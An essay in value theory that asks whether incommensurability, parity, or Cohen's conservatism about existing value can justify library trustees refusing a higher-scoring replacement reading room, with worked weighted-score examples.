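# Incommensurable values as grounds for refusing better-scoring replacements

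## Replacements, overall scores and two grounds for refusing

Two options are incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang argue that some pairs of options are incommensurable. Critics attribute such cases to ignorance or to the vagueness of "better". The dispute matters when someone is offered a replacement for something they value, and the replacement scores higher overall. If the two things are incommensurable, the replacement is not better, though people take its higher score to show that it is. An owner who refused it would then not be turning down an improvement.

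Suppose a library has an old reading room, E. The trustees rate E 9 out of 10 for character, because of its fine panelling, and 5 for usefulness, because it has bad light and hardly any sockets. An architect offers to replace it with a new room, R, the design of which the trustees rate 4 for character and 9 for usefulness. They agree to weight character at 0.4 and usefulness at 0.6.

| Room | Character | Usefulness | Overall score |
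|---|---|---|---|
| E (existing) | 9 | 5 | 6.6 |
| R (replacement) | 4 | 9 | 7.0 |

R leads by 0.4. Some trustees still want to keep E and would like to defend that choice without renegotiating the ratings.

### What the score takes for granted

"R is better" is incomplete until someone says in what respect, which Chang calls the covering consideration. E is better in character and R in usefulness. An overall claim needs a more inclusive covering consideration, perhaps goodness as a reading room for this library, and the trustees must all mean the same one. Otherwise, a trustee who is thinking of the readers and another who is thinking of the city's architecture can give opposite verdicts without disagreeing.

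An ordinal comparison puts options in order, while a cardinal comparison also gives the distances between them. The order on each value is easy to state (E first for character, R first for usefulness), but it doesn't decide which room is better overall, since each wins once. The overall score depends on the distances. Suppose the trustees had given R an 8 for usefulness instead of a 9, so that it led E by three points instead of four. The order on both values would be the same, but R's total would drop to 6.4 and E would win.

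The result also depends on the weight. If w is the weight on character, E scores 9w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + 4w, and R scores 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w. The totals are equal at w = 4/9, or about 0.44. Trustees who weighted the two values equally would find E ahead, 7.0 to 6.5.

Nobody can measure a room's character precisely, but that alone does not let a trustee deny that R is better. A reader can be sure that one novel is better than another without knowing by how much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that some writers call things incommensurable when people can compare them but not cardinally. The entry reserves the word for pairs that lack even an ordinal ranking, and the trustee needs incommensurability in this stronger sense.

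Usage also varies on whether "incommensurable" and "incomparable" mean the same thing. Raz, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the terms interchangeably, whereas Chang separates them. In *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, Chang (1997) argued that no bearers of value are incomparable and that they can be compared in more varied ways than people commonly suppose. The distinction is worth keeping because incommensurable options may still be comparable in some way other than better, worse or equal, while no positive comparison of any kind holds between incomparable options.

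The two remaining structural assumptions are completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that, of any two options, one is better or they are equal. Transitivity means that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A weighted sum always satisfies both, because it gives each option a number and numbers can always be ordered this way. The trustees therefore can't cite their result as evidence that one room is better or that the two are equal, since any ratings and weights would have produced a ranking, even for two options where neither is true.

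Philosophers have doubted both assumptions. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel 2015) retells Larry Temkin's case against transitivity, which starts with a very long life that contains two years of excruciating torture. That life seems better than an equally long one with four years of slightly milder torture, which seems better than one with eight years of still milder torture. Enough steps of this kind lead to a life whose extra burden is one more mosquito bite a month. Transitivity implies that this last life is worse than the one with two years of torture, which hardly anyone can believe. Nebel thinks this gives some reason to use the status quo as a reference point for comparisons. Raz and Chang instead deny completeness, and a trustee who follows them needs it to fail only between E and R.

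### Cohen's bias towards existing value

A trustee could also accept all these assumptions, agree that R is better, and still vote to keep E. The best-known defence of that vote comes from G. A. Cohen, an Oxford political philosopher and socialist whose conservatism concerned valuable things, not party politics. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen 2011) defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something of greater value could replace it. A person may value a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, which Cohen called particular value, or because of its special relation to them, which he called personal value. He added, more briefly, that people must accept some things as given and not shape everything to their own aims.

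Most of the paper is about particular value, and that part of the argument depends on the difference between a thing and the value it carries. Somebody who cares only about the value has no reason to regret losing the thing, so long as at least as much value turns up elsewhere. Cohen thought this a mistaken attitude to anything with intrinsic value. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2021) quotes a passage in which Cohen imagined someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a merely somewhat better one. To that person, the statue mattered only instrumentally, as "a vessel of aesthetic value". *Cohen-Conservatism revisited* (Chappell 2008), a blog report of a workshop with Cohen, quotes a related remark. One can properly say that one will value a new acquisition until something better turns up. But "I shall cherish this until something better comes along" could not express a decision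 to cherish, though it might be a correct prediction.

In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) tested the idea on a case with no uncertainty. Michelangelo could break up his David and use its uniquely rare material for an Eve that everyone agrees would be more beautiful. On Cohen's view, he should keep the David.

The bias has limits. Pugh and colleagues report that Cohen allowed replacement when the gain is large enough, though the owner should still lament what the exchange destroyed, and that he thought justice always takes priority over the bias. He declined to say how large the gain must be. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Brighouse 2007) quotes a 2007 draft in which Cohen wrote that philosophers like him care more about which ingredients go into the cake than about the proportions. Brighouse objected that how much one value counts against another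 is surely a philosophical question, and that people want it answered when they have to act. The trustees want an answer too, but they cannot learn from Cohen whether R's lead of 0.4 is large enough.

Ralf Bader, in a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the 2012 collection that contains the paper, turned the bias into an inequality. Let x and y stand for the intrinsic value of the existing thing and of its replacement, and let Δ(x) be the additional value that the existing thing has as the particular thing it is. Then y should replace x only if

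y − x > Δ(x).

Suppose Δ(E) is 0.5. R's lead of 0.4 is smaller, so the trustees keep E. A grander design with a total of 7.3 would lead by 0.7, so they should build it.

Bader points out that both sides of the inequality presuppose comparability. The left side is the difference in value between the two rooms, which requires a cardinal scale that covers both. The right side puts the weight of keeping E on the same scale, so that a gain can exceed it. If E and R are incommensurable, there is no quantity R − E, and the test yields neither "replace" nor "keep".

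Bader also considers a deontic reading, on which existing things have no extra value but do have a status that people must respect. He finds this reading more promising, though he takes Cohen to have meant the one based on value. The deontic reading depends less on arithmetic but still requires comparison, because a duty can give way to sufficiently large gains only if those gains have a size.

His main objection to the extra value is that it attaches to whatever exists, including R. Suppose R would also gain 0.5 once it was built. Before the exchange, the trustees stand to lose 7.1 and gain only 7.0, so they should dread it. Once the room is finished, they have lost 7.1 and gained 7.5, so they should be pleased. They would also have no reason to correct their mistake. They should have chosen the 7.3 design over R at the start, but its lead of 0.3 over R's original 7.0 is now too small to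 justify a second rebuilding.

There is also a gap earlier in the argument. Nebel agrees that people should not care about valuable things merely for the sake of their value, but denies that they therefore have a duty to keep them. Someone might treasure a dress because it was Princess Diana's, then lose it while acquiring another of hers that is just as valuable, without ever having regarded either as a mere container for value. Similarly, a pleasant sensation is good in itself, yet nobody has reason to hang on to one when a slightly better one is available. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley 2024) borrows Samuel Scheffler's case of a painter who cares directly about making new works but not particularly about preserving art. Quigley bases the bias on people's attachments to what they have, and defends a moderate form of it because it makes contentment possible.

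O'Brien (2021), in *Conservatism Reconsidered*, argues that Cohen's own examples do not favour his thesis over ordinary theories of value, and offers a purer example. In one history, a valuable object has always existed until it is destroyed at a certain moment. In the other, the same object comes into existence at that moment and lasts for ever. Anyone who prefers the second history, in which nothing is destroyed, has some sympathy with Cohen. Quigley accepts that the case isolates the intuition, but doubts that anything so abstract can explain how strongly people feel about ordinary replacements.

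One argument for keeping E resembles Cohen's but is quite different. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) notes that a consequentialist can count historical significance as a source of value in its own right. So the trustees should check whether their 9 for character already includes the room's history. If it does not, and history adds more than 0.4 to E's total, then E scores higher and they are just keeping the better room. In a variant of the Michelangelo case, Pugh and colleagues imagine that he has only just finished the Eve when he sees how to turn it into something finer. Destroying the new Eve seems much easier to accept than destroying the David, though both exist, which suggests that history often explains our reluctance to replace things.

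### Granting that R is better, or denying it

Cohen accepts that the replacement is better but refuses it anyway, whereas someone who argues from incommensurability denies that it is better. Two trustees who hold these positions would both vote against the replacement, but some changes to the case would lead them to vote differently.

If E and R were only two sets of drawings for an empty site, Cohen's follower would lose her ground for refusing R. As Chappell says, a person choosing in advance among hypothetical alternatives should presumably pick the best. He uses Cohen's example of a Tintoretto and a slightly better Picasso to illustrate that the Tintoretto is easy to pass up but hard to give up once you have it. The empty site makes no difference to the trustee who relies on incommensurability, because if the finished rooms can't be ranked, the plans can't be either.

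A different offer might be a sensitive refurbishment that amounts to a new room, with the same 9 for character and 5.5 for usefulness, for a total of 6.9. It is better than E on any weighting that gives usefulness some weight, so the trustee who relies on incommensurability has to concede that it is better. Cohen's follower can still refuse, because the gain of 0.3 is less than Δ(E), which is 0.5. Incommensurability therefore justifies fewer refusals of this kind, since it applies only to replacements that give up some of one value to get more of another.

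Cohen's abstract does not mention incommensurability, and it describes the replacement as something "of greater value". A commenter on Chappell's report asked whether the point was incommensurability between plural values. Chappell answered that the alternatives may be "perfectly commensurable". The commenter then cited Isaiah Berlin's pluralism, on which a gain in one kind of value cannot really compensate for the loss of another. Chappell replied that people can compare a better-paid job with one that would bring more friends, and choose the money, but that giving up a friend they already have for money is very different, a difference that pluralism alone does not explain.

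Nebel's 2015 paper similarly distinguishes Cohen-style conservatism from the economist Michael Mandler's account of keeping the status quo, which starts from incomplete preferences and appeals to the good effects of a policy of keeping it. So Cohen's case does not need incommensurability, though a person could consistently believe in both.

The two trustees therefore have to prove different things. Cohen's follower has to show that there is a reason to preserve existing valuable things beyond the value they carry, and that in this case the reason outweighs a gain of 0.4. She also has to answer the suspicion of status quo bias, the tendency to prefer a state of affairs because it is the current one. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised the reversal test to identify irrational cases of this bias. Under the test, someone who opposes a change in one direction and would also oppose the opposite change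 should explain why the present position happens to be the best. Nebel thinks Cohen's principle gives her a partial answer, because a change in either direction may destroy an existing thing of value. But this reason may be too weak to settle the matter, and Nebel warns that people will be tempted to give it too much weight.

The other trustee has to show that "R is better than E" is false, which is harder than showing that it is doubtful. Colleagues who argue over the weights, or who cannot make up their minds, may simply not know which room is better. She also has to rule out that the rooms are equally good, usually by showing that a small improvement to one of them would not make it the better room. If she follows Chang, she has to explain what it means for two rooms to be on a par as well. Even then, she has not given a reason that favours E, which Cohen's argument does if it works. If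 the rooms are incommensurable, neither is better than the other, so she has so far given the trustees no more reason to keep the old room than to build the new one.

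## Raz's argument that some options cannot be ranked

In chapter 13 of *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz describes someone who could become either a lawyer or a clarinettist, and would succeed at both. After finding out all she can about the two careers, she judges that neither would be better for her. Raz thought a small change to the case shows that they aren't equally good either. If they were, a slight improvement to the legal career would make it better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to. Chang, in the *Introduction* to a 1997 collection on incommensurability, instead improves the musical career by ten dollars of salary. It seems just as reasonable to deny that this makes music the better career.

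Chang named this the small-improvement argument. In the general form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, where every comparison concerns the same respect, it runs:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A is not better than B, not worse than B, and not equal to B.

Premise 1 rules out A being better or worse than B, which leaves only equality among the usual three possibilities. But if A+ is better than A, and A is exactly as good as B, then by transitivity A+ must be better than B. This contradicts premise 3, so A and B are not equally good. The argument is older than Raz. Leonard Savage hinted at a version about preferences in 1954, Duncan Luce published one in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa, and Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974.

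Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, notes that Raz called the pattern a "failure of transitivity". The phrase can mislead, because "better than" remains transitive. The relation that fails to be transitive is "neither better nor worse than". It holds between the original legal career and the musical one, and between the musical career and the improved legal one, but not between the two legal careers, since one is plainly better. Equality is transitive, so this relation cannot be equality. Anyone who gave up transitivity altogether, as Temkin's examples tempt people to do, would also have to give up this argument, because she could then call A and B equal and still deny that A+ is better than B.

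### Sockets against panelling

R+ is the architect's new reading room with a few more sockets, which raise its usefulness rating from 9 to 9.1 and make it better than R. If R and E were equally good, R+ would have to be better than E, and a few sockets would be enough to justify removing the panelling. Many people would deny that, and they would probably also deny that one better lamp in the old room would make E better than R.

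The trustees' scoring method cannot accommodate these judgements. If character has a weight of 4/9, E and R tie at about 6.78, but R+ scores 6.83, which is higher than both. With any other weight, either E or R scores higher than the other. Changing the ratings would not help, because any score higher than one of two tied scores is also higher than the other.

The trustee who wants to keep E has reason to rule out equality, even though "R is better than E" would also be false if the rooms were equal, because a tie would give her very little protection. The architect could add the extra sockets the next day, and R would then be better. If the rooms are incommensurable, an improvement of that size would not make R better, though a large enough one still might.

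The argument helps her less with the question that divides the trustees, which is whether the replacement is an improvement. Applied to the two rooms, premise 1 includes the claim that R is not better than E, which a colleague who trusts the scores will dispute. Premise 3 is even harder for him to accept. Since R+ is better than R, accepting that R+ is not better than E would commit him to the same claim about R. She therefore can't use the argument to convince him. It works on people who have looked at both rooms, judged that neither is better, and are about to conclude that they are equally good.

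Premise 1 also doesn't follow from the fact that each room is better on one value. Chang compares driving to work with taking the train. The train spares the commuter the traffic, but driving is still more relaxing if the tracks are rickety and the timetable is unreliable. In the same way, a panelled broom cupboard might have more character than R and still be useless as a reading room. Raz also held that some goods, such as novels and war films, cannot be compared because they belong to different genres. Chang similarly replies that an outstanding example of one kind of thing can be clearly better than a dreadful example of another. A trustee who thinks that neither E nor R is better has to defend that judgement about these two rooms, with their actual light, sockets and panelling.

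### What Raz took the failure to be

Raz's definition of incommensurability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, does not depend on what anyone knows about the options. If someone choosing between careers in law and music merely didn't know which was better, she would have a reason to find out more. On Raz's view, there may be no ranking to discover. She can reason that both careers are worth choosing, but she must then choose between them by an act of will. Raz distinguished incommensurability from cases in which language is too imprecise for a comparison to be either true or false, though several of his critics think all the supposed examples of incommensurability are of that kind.

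Raz also denied that "roughly equal" describes the situation. People use the phrase when two things differ only slightly in value, or when it hardly matters which one they choose. A slight difference in favour of law would still make law better, and the choice between law and music matters a great deal because it will shape most of a working life. Raz thought incommensurable options may be roughly equal in value but need not be. He held that two options are incommensurable if neither is better and a small improvement to one would not make it better than the other. He did not consider this condition necessary, so options that fail to meet it might still be incommensurable.

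### Money for a month without one's spouse

Raz's other argument starts from how people respond to certain offers. Many people would refuse a stranger's offer of a large sum to leave their spouse for a month, and would be indignant at the suggestion that they might accept. In *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, Chang (2001) explains how Raz interpreted such reactions, using friendship as her main example. She assumes there that better, worse and equal are the only ways things can compare, so her "incomparable" means the same as "incommensurable".

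Raz holds that the refusal and the indignation are part of what makes the relationship what it is, so someone who would name a price does not have a friendship or a marriage, even if he calls it one. The responses that a relationship demands depend on what Raz called social forms, which include shared beliefs, folklore, high culture and common metaphors. A convention of friendship may require a person to listen to a depressed friend and help her find a doctor, and it forbids him to use her depression to get a favour from her or to give up her company for money.

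Yet people often accept a better-paid job in another city, knowing they will see less of their friends, and nobody finds this outrageous. Raz explained the difference by what the acts symbolise. Companionship is "but one ingredient in a complex pattern of life including work", and each person may strike a balance between the two. Taking cash for not seeing someone treats their company as merchandise. Chang similarly notes that most people would refuse a lump sum for exposing themselves to a known carcinogen, while many accept a higher wage for a job that exposes them to one.

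In Chang's reconstruction, Raz's argument leaves only one belief that could explain why people refuse to trade companionship for money, which is that friendship and money are incommensurable. Raz rejected the explanation that they think companionship is worth more, because anyone who believed this should be happy to buy a friend, and people are no keener to buy friends than to sell them. If they thought friendship was worth less than money, or exactly as much, their refusal could hardly express a high regard for it.

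Raz recognized that someone could rank companionship above money and still refuse to trade either for the other, if she ranked avoiding such exchanges above both. He replied that most people do not value these things this way. If they thought companionship better than money, they would have to condemn those who forgo companionship to get rich as acting against reason. He believed that most people see such a life as poorer in some respects and richer in others, much as they regard someone who neglects a gift for music to pursue other goals.

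Raz concluded that a belief in incommensurability is "itself a qualification for having certain relations", just as respect for the other person is. In his view, a man who says that money matters more to him than friends has not made a mistake, so long as he realises that he is therefore incapable of having friends.

This argument covers a narrow range of offers. According to Chang, when Raz and those who argue like him refer to "money", they must mean the ordinary goods that it buys, such as a new car or a luxury cruise. The argument does not cover a million dollars that would pay for a mother's life-saving operation, because the choice is then between a friendship and her life. Nor does it cover an offer to replace one friend with a wittier and more reliable one, which is not an offer of money. It could easily be extended to that offer, because a person who was willing to replace a friend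 whenever a better-scoring candidate appeared would also seem to lack friends, but the extension needs its own premise about what friendship requires.

This argument is harder to apply to reading rooms. People constantly price and compare buildings, and a trustee who judges R better than E does not show that she never appreciated E. The architect's offer is also more like the job in another city than the stranger's cash, since a library has a legitimate interest in both character and usefulness and must balance them. A chapel or a war memorial might be different, if a community's refusal to weigh it against convenience is part of holding it sacred. Of the two arguments, only the small-improvement argument applies to an ordinary reading room.

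### Chang's objections

Even for friendship, the result is limited. If the required belief comes with membership of a social practice, friendship and money are incommensurable for people who take part in the practice but may be comparable for others. Raz recognised no neutral standpoint from which one side could be right. Chang calls this "a mere shadow of incomparability as it is usually understood", because the truth would vary from person to person even among the perfectly rational. A refusal on this ground loses much of its force in an argument, because the person refusing could say only that the claim that the offer is better is false for people who share her practice, not that it is false for the person making it.

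Having to believe something also doesn't make it true. In an analogy Chang borrows from G. E. Moore, nobody can hold a belief while believing that it is false, but it may still be false. Friendship could in principle oblige people to believe something untrue about it. Or it might oblige them only to treat money as irrelevant when they are considering an offer, and leave them free to reach another view in a philosophy seminar.

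It is doubtful that friendship requires believing that friendship and money cannot be compared. Someone offered a dollar to give up a friend can judge that the friendship is worth more and still be a friend, and Chang suspects that every genuine friend would make the same judgment. Someone who has never considered whether friendship and money are comparable might, when asked, say that they are. It would be strange if that answer revealed that none of her friendships had been genuine. A philosophical opinion could not reveal that, though her willingness to sell a friend for a dollar would.

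Chang's objection from symmetry is stronger. If friendship is incommensurable with money, then money is equally incommensurable with friendship, so it is hard to see how believing this could express a high regard for friendship in particular. Similarly, saying that a career in law is incommensurable with a career playing the clarinet does not express a high regard for law. Chang thinks the argument is appealing because "incomparable" can also mean "far better than anything else", as when a critic calls a pianist's Chopin incomparable. The belief that friendship is not for sale does express high regard, but it is compatible with the belief that friendship is better than any amount of money.

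She also doubts that people would refuse to buy friends. They can't buy them, because friendship grows out of concern for the other person, which payment can't immediately produce. But if God offered a lonely man a shared history with a friend in exchange for his yacht, the man would accept, and he should.

For these cases, Chang proposes a relation called emphatic betterness. A is emphatically better than B if A is better than B and than anything else of B's type that is no worse than B. If her friendship with Eve is better than a million dollars, and would remain so however many dollars were added, it is emphatically better than the million. The relation holds between particular things, so it does not make every friendship better than every fortune. Chang's stilted acquaintance with her butcher, for example, is a friendship of sorts and has some value, but a million dollars' worth of ordinary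 goods is better. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, still treats the supposed incommensurability of friendship and money as emphatic comparability.

If she is right, a person who refuses to sell a close friend is turning down something worse, and can defend the refusal without a theory of incommensurability. The proposal also shows that refusing a sweetened offer is, on its own, poor evidence of incommensurability, because incommensurability and emphatic betterness both predict that another thousand dollars will make no difference. To tell them apart, one has to ask whether what the person keeps is better than what she declines. The person choosing between two careers judged at the outset that neither was better, but few people would say that about a close friendship and a dollar.

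### Anderson on pointless comparisons

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson also holds that friendship and money are incommensurable, but she does not make this relative to a social practice. She is a pragmatist about value. On her view, to call a thing good is roughly to say that it is rational to value it, for example by admiring, loving or respecting it. Comparative judgements must likewise have some practical use to be true. From this she derives what she calls the "no good reasons principle", which says that two goods are incommensurable if there is no good reason to compare their overall values. Chang distinguishes three ways in which Anderson thinks there can be no such reason, and rejects each.

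A comparison that is silly or boring in the abstract can still be useful on a particular occasion. Anderson imagines a Michelin guide to the ten billion greatest artworks, which only "philistines, snobs, and prigs" would want to compile. But the judge of a youth art contest may have to choose between a piece of doggerel and some subway graffiti, and their aesthetic merits will then matter, perhaps along with other considerations. Chang cannot think of any comparison for which no such occasion could arise. The trustees have such an occasion, since they are about to vote on two rooms.

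Anderson says that in other cases it makes sense to leave the choice to whim. A diner may pick the chocolate cake over the passion fruit mousse because she feels like it. But she may still have a reason to compare the desserts even if she needs no reason to choose one, and she might well want to know which is more nutritious. Philosophers also worry about incommensurability mainly because of choices that do call for reasons, and a whim would not be enough for those.

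Anderson's remaining suggestion concerns goods that play different roles in deliberation. Some goods have a weight, which people can add up and maximise, while others have a status, which determines how people must treat them. Someone choosing between her mother's life and a friendship asks what she owes to each, not which has more value on a common scale. Because the roles differ so much, Anderson concludes that comparing the values would be incoherent.

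Chang answers that comparison does not require a scale of that kind. A friendship is better than a stick of bubble gum, though no unit measures both. A Monet is aesthetically better than a child's finger painting because of the quality of what it achieves, and need not contain more of some single ingredient. People can also compare options without trying to maximise anything, as when they look for one that is good enough. Anderson's distinction may therefore give the trustees a reason to distrust a table that converts panelling and sockets into points, but it does not show that the new room isn't better.

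## Chang's argument that unranked options can be on a par

In the small-improvement argument, neither option is better and the two are not equally good. Raz concluded that such options cannot be compared. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, thinks this goes too far because it assumes that if two things are comparable, then one is better or they are equally good. She calls this assumption the Trichotomy Thesis. She thinks that some options are comparable even though none of these relations holds, and she calls them "on a par". Her main example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo.

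The idea of parity would contradict itself if "comparable" simply meant "better, worse or equally good". Chang answers this objection in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* with a story about two people fishing. One comes from a community that recognises only "better" and "worse". When the other says that their fish are equally good, he is baffled, because he thinks the fish must be incomparable if neither is better. He seems to have overlooked a way in which fish can compare, and not just to be using the word "comparable" differently. People who recognise only three relations may have overlooked parity in the same way.

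That is why her definition of incomparability, as the absence of any positive relation of value, does not list the relations in advance. Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, explains that a positive relation is a way in which things do relate, like "better than", whereas "not worse than" only rules something out. (In these later papers, she reserves "incommensurable" for things that no common unit measures.)

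She describes parity in terms of differences in value, which can have a size and a direction. If A is better than B, the difference has some size and favours A. If they are equally good, the difference is zero. If they are incomparable, there is no difference in value between them, not even a zero one. If they are on a par, the difference has some size but favours neither. For example, Mozart and Michelangelo were creative in very different ways, but their creativity falls in the same overall range because both were geniuses.

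Chang thinks a difference with a size but no direction sounds odd because people expect value to behave like length or weight. Nothing is on a par with itself, because everything is exactly as good as itself. Parity, like "neither better nor worse", is not transitive. These points don't prove that two things are ever on a par, which Chang argues for separately.

### From a very bad sculptor to Michelangelo

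Suppose the small-improvement argument works for Mozart and Michelangelo, so that neither was more creative and they were not equally creative. Chang imagines Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor. Mozart was plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. She then imagines a long series of sculptors running from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each differing only slightly from the next, in a single respect of creativity.

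Chang then relies on her Small Unidimensional Difference Principle: if two very different things are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, so he is also comparable with a sculptor very slightly better than Talentlessi, then with one slightly better again, and eventually with Michelangelo. Since neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative and they were not equally creative, they must compare in a fourth way.

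Chang's argument is meant to persuade even someone who thinks that two things can each be comparable with a third but not with each other, so she does not assume that comparability is transitive. If she did, she would not need the series, because Mozart and Michelangelo are both comparable with Talentlessi.

The trustees could build a similar series from a very bad version of the architect's design, rated 4 for character and 1 for usefulness. E, at 9 and 5, is clearly better. Raising that design's usefulness by a tenth of a point eighty times produces R. Anyone who thinks that E and R are incomparable seems forced to say that one of those steps, perhaps adding a few sockets, turned a room that was comparable with E into one that was not.

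Chang admits that the principle does not hold everywhere. Suppose nobody can weigh your well-being against mine, and we rank outcomes by the Pareto rule, on which one outcome is better than another if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off. An outcome that gives you 10 and me 9 is then incomparable with one that gives you 9 and me 10. If your 9 rises to 10, the second outcome becomes better than the first, so a single point has made incomparable outcomes comparable. Chang therefore limits the principle to comparisons in which people can balance one respect against another.

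Another exception arises when many small changes bring in a new value. Chang considers raising a lawyer's salary step by step from $82,000 to $515,600. At some point the lawyer joins the very rich, which may matter to the comparison in a way that the earlier increases did not. But Chang needs only one series in which nothing like this happens, and she thinks the series of sculptors is one.

### Boot on what changes along the way

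Boot argues that the principle fails even within these limits. Career A scores 10 for salary and 5 for working environment, while career B scores 5 for salary and 10 for environment. A poor career that scores 1 for salary and 5 for environment is worse than B in both respects, so comparing it with B requires no trade-off. Once its salary score rises above 5, it is better than B in salary but still worse in environment, and someone has to weigh the two. Being able to compare the careers before that point does not show that anyone can weigh salary against environment. In the trustees' series, this change comes when usefulness passes 5.

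Chang limited the argument to cases of balancing in answer to a similar comment from a referee. She suggests starting the series from an option that has some advantage, such as a career with 6 for salary and 5 for environment. Boot replies that if this career's lead over B in salary is trivial, people can ignore it, so they still aren't weighing anything. If the lead is significant, anyone who says that B's better environment outweighs it assumes that such weighing is possible, which was the point in dispute. Even if B is clearly better at the start, the series eventually reaches careers that a person may reasonably choose over B or reject, which some philosophers regard as the mark of incomparability.

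Boot is right that the series does not prove that trade-offs are possible, but it is less clear that he has found where comparability ends. A room rated 4 and 5.1 beats E by a tenth of a point in usefulness and trails it by five points in character, and almost everyone would readily call E better. Boot can reply that the lead in usefulness is too small to count. But then comparability ends when the lead becomes significant, and there is no precise point at which that happens.

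### Elson's comparison with heaps

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's argument may be a sorites (from the Greek for "heap"). A sorites moves by tiny steps across a blurred boundary, which can lead to false conclusions. For example, one could argue that someone with £1 is not rich, and that another pound never makes a person rich, so someone with a million pounds is not rich.

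Chang had anticipated the worry. She pointed out that some sound arguments have the same form, such as the proof that every number reached by repeatedly adding one to zero is a natural number. She also suggested that "comparable" is not vague, because things cannot be more or less comparable the way people can be more or less bald. She conceded that this might not settle the matter. Her main reply was that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of "better", "worse" or "equally good".

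Elson answers that the vagueness need not lie in the comparison between Mozart and Michelangelo. "Rich" is vague even though a millionaire is clearly rich. Similarly, someone can hold that Mozart and Michelangelo are definitely incomparable and that the vagueness lies lower down the series, among mediocre sculptors who may be either worse than Mozart or incomparable with him. The principle would still seem just as convincing, for the same reason that it seems absurd for one pound to make someone rich.

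Chang had also argued that if two things are definitely not related by "better", "worse" or "equally good", it could be vague whether they are "comparable" only if there were a fourth relation. That argument does not apply to the mediocre sculptors, because it is not definite that they are not worse than Mozart.

The alternative is that comparability ends at a precise point in the series. Chang's principle rules this out only by denying that there is such a point. A philosopher who believes there is one will want a reason to accept the principle, and Elson thinks that any such reason would make the series unnecessary. Andersson (2016), in *Parity and Comparability*, likewise argues that assuming the principle may beg the question, and adds that it severely limits the room for incomparability. Chang leaves some room by making an exception for values that nobody can balance, but her critics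 think this exception may cover Mozart and Michelangelo, or law and music.

Elson does not claim to have refuted parity, or even to have shown that the argument is definitely a sorites. We can be sure that the argument about money is flawed because everyone knows that a millionaire is rich, but nobody is entitled to the same confidence that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable.

In her later paper, Chang says that the case for parity "has to be made piecemeal", and expects the most persuasive arguments to show that parity plays a philosophical role that nothing else can. She also asks why anyone should think two careers incomparable if, as careers, they are in the same neighbourhood. That question seems more useful to the trustees than the series of sculptors. They want a good reading room, agree that character and usefulness both contribute to one, and can easily think of designs so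 good or so bad that the trade-off is obvious. This makes it plausible that E and R are comparable, but does not prove it.

### What parity adds for the trustees

If E and R are on a par, R is not better, so the trustee who wants to keep E can deny her colleague's claim just as she could if the rooms were incomparable. But she can no longer say that the two kinds of value are too different to weigh. If enough usefulness, or a mixture of usefulness and character, can make up for the lost panelling, then a good enough design will be better than E, and she could not refuse it on the ground that the two are on a par.

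Parity between E and R does not guarantee that some other design is better than E, and incomparability between them would not rule it out. Chang thinks that large enough improvements nearly always decide a comparison. The limit comes from the possibility of balancing, which also makes parity more plausible than incomparability in this case.

Boot argues that parity makes no difference to the choice between E and R. Whether the rooms are on a par or incomparable, neither is better or worse than the other, so the trustees may choose either. Chang disagrees, because she holds that nobody can justify a choice between incomparable alternatives. She has also developed an account of how people can commit themselves to one of two options on a par. But Boot seems to be right about which rooms the trustees may vote for, and the practical value of parity lies in what it suggests about better offers.

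### A range of reasonable weights

To say how much better an offer must be, the trustees need a more precise account of parity. Rabinowicz (2007), in *Modeling parity and incomparability*, builds one out of preferences, which he understands as dispositions to make a reasoned choice. Developing a proposal by the philosopher Joshua Gert, he defines the relations as follows:

- x is better than y if reason requires people to prefer x.
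- x and y are equally good if reason requires indifference between them.
- x and y are on a par if it is permissible to prefer x and also permissible to prefer y.
- x and y are incomparable if it is impermissible to prefer either or to be indifferent.

Rabinowicz thinks incomparability is easy to find between things of fundamentally different kinds, such as a person and a state of affairs. He is less sure that two options are ever incomparable when the same covering consideration applies to both. He suggests that the most promising examples are tragic choices, such as a mother choosing which of her children to save. Her preferring one child may be as wrong as her being indifferent, whereas choosing a reading room doesn't raise this problem.

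Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, likewise represent a comparison by the class of all permissible preference orderings. One option is better than another if it ranks higher in every such ordering. If each option ranks higher in some of the orderings, the two are on a par.

Each reasonable way for the trustees to weight character and usefulness gives one ordering of the rooms. Suppose they agree that character can get any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 and usefulness gets the rest.

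| Room | Character | Usefulness | Score with 0.4 on character | Score with 0.6 on character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (existing) | 9 | 5 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| R (replacement) | 4 | 9 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| R with better desks | 4 | 9.5 | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| A grander design | 6 | 10 | 8.4 | 7.6 |

Each score rises or falls steadily as the weight changes, so a room that leads at both ends of the range leads throughout. R leads E at a weight of 0.4 and trails it at 0.6, so the two are on a par. R's original lead of 0.4 came from the reasonable weighting that favours it most. A trustee who prefers R on that weighting makes no mistake, but she would be wrong to say that everyone must agree with her.

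Better desks raise R's score on every weighting, but E still scores higher at 0.6, so the verdict does not change. The grander design scores higher than E on every weighting, by 1.8 points at one end of the range and 0.2 at the other, so it is better than E. A trustee who still wanted to keep the old room could no longer appeal to parity and would need a reason like Cohen's.

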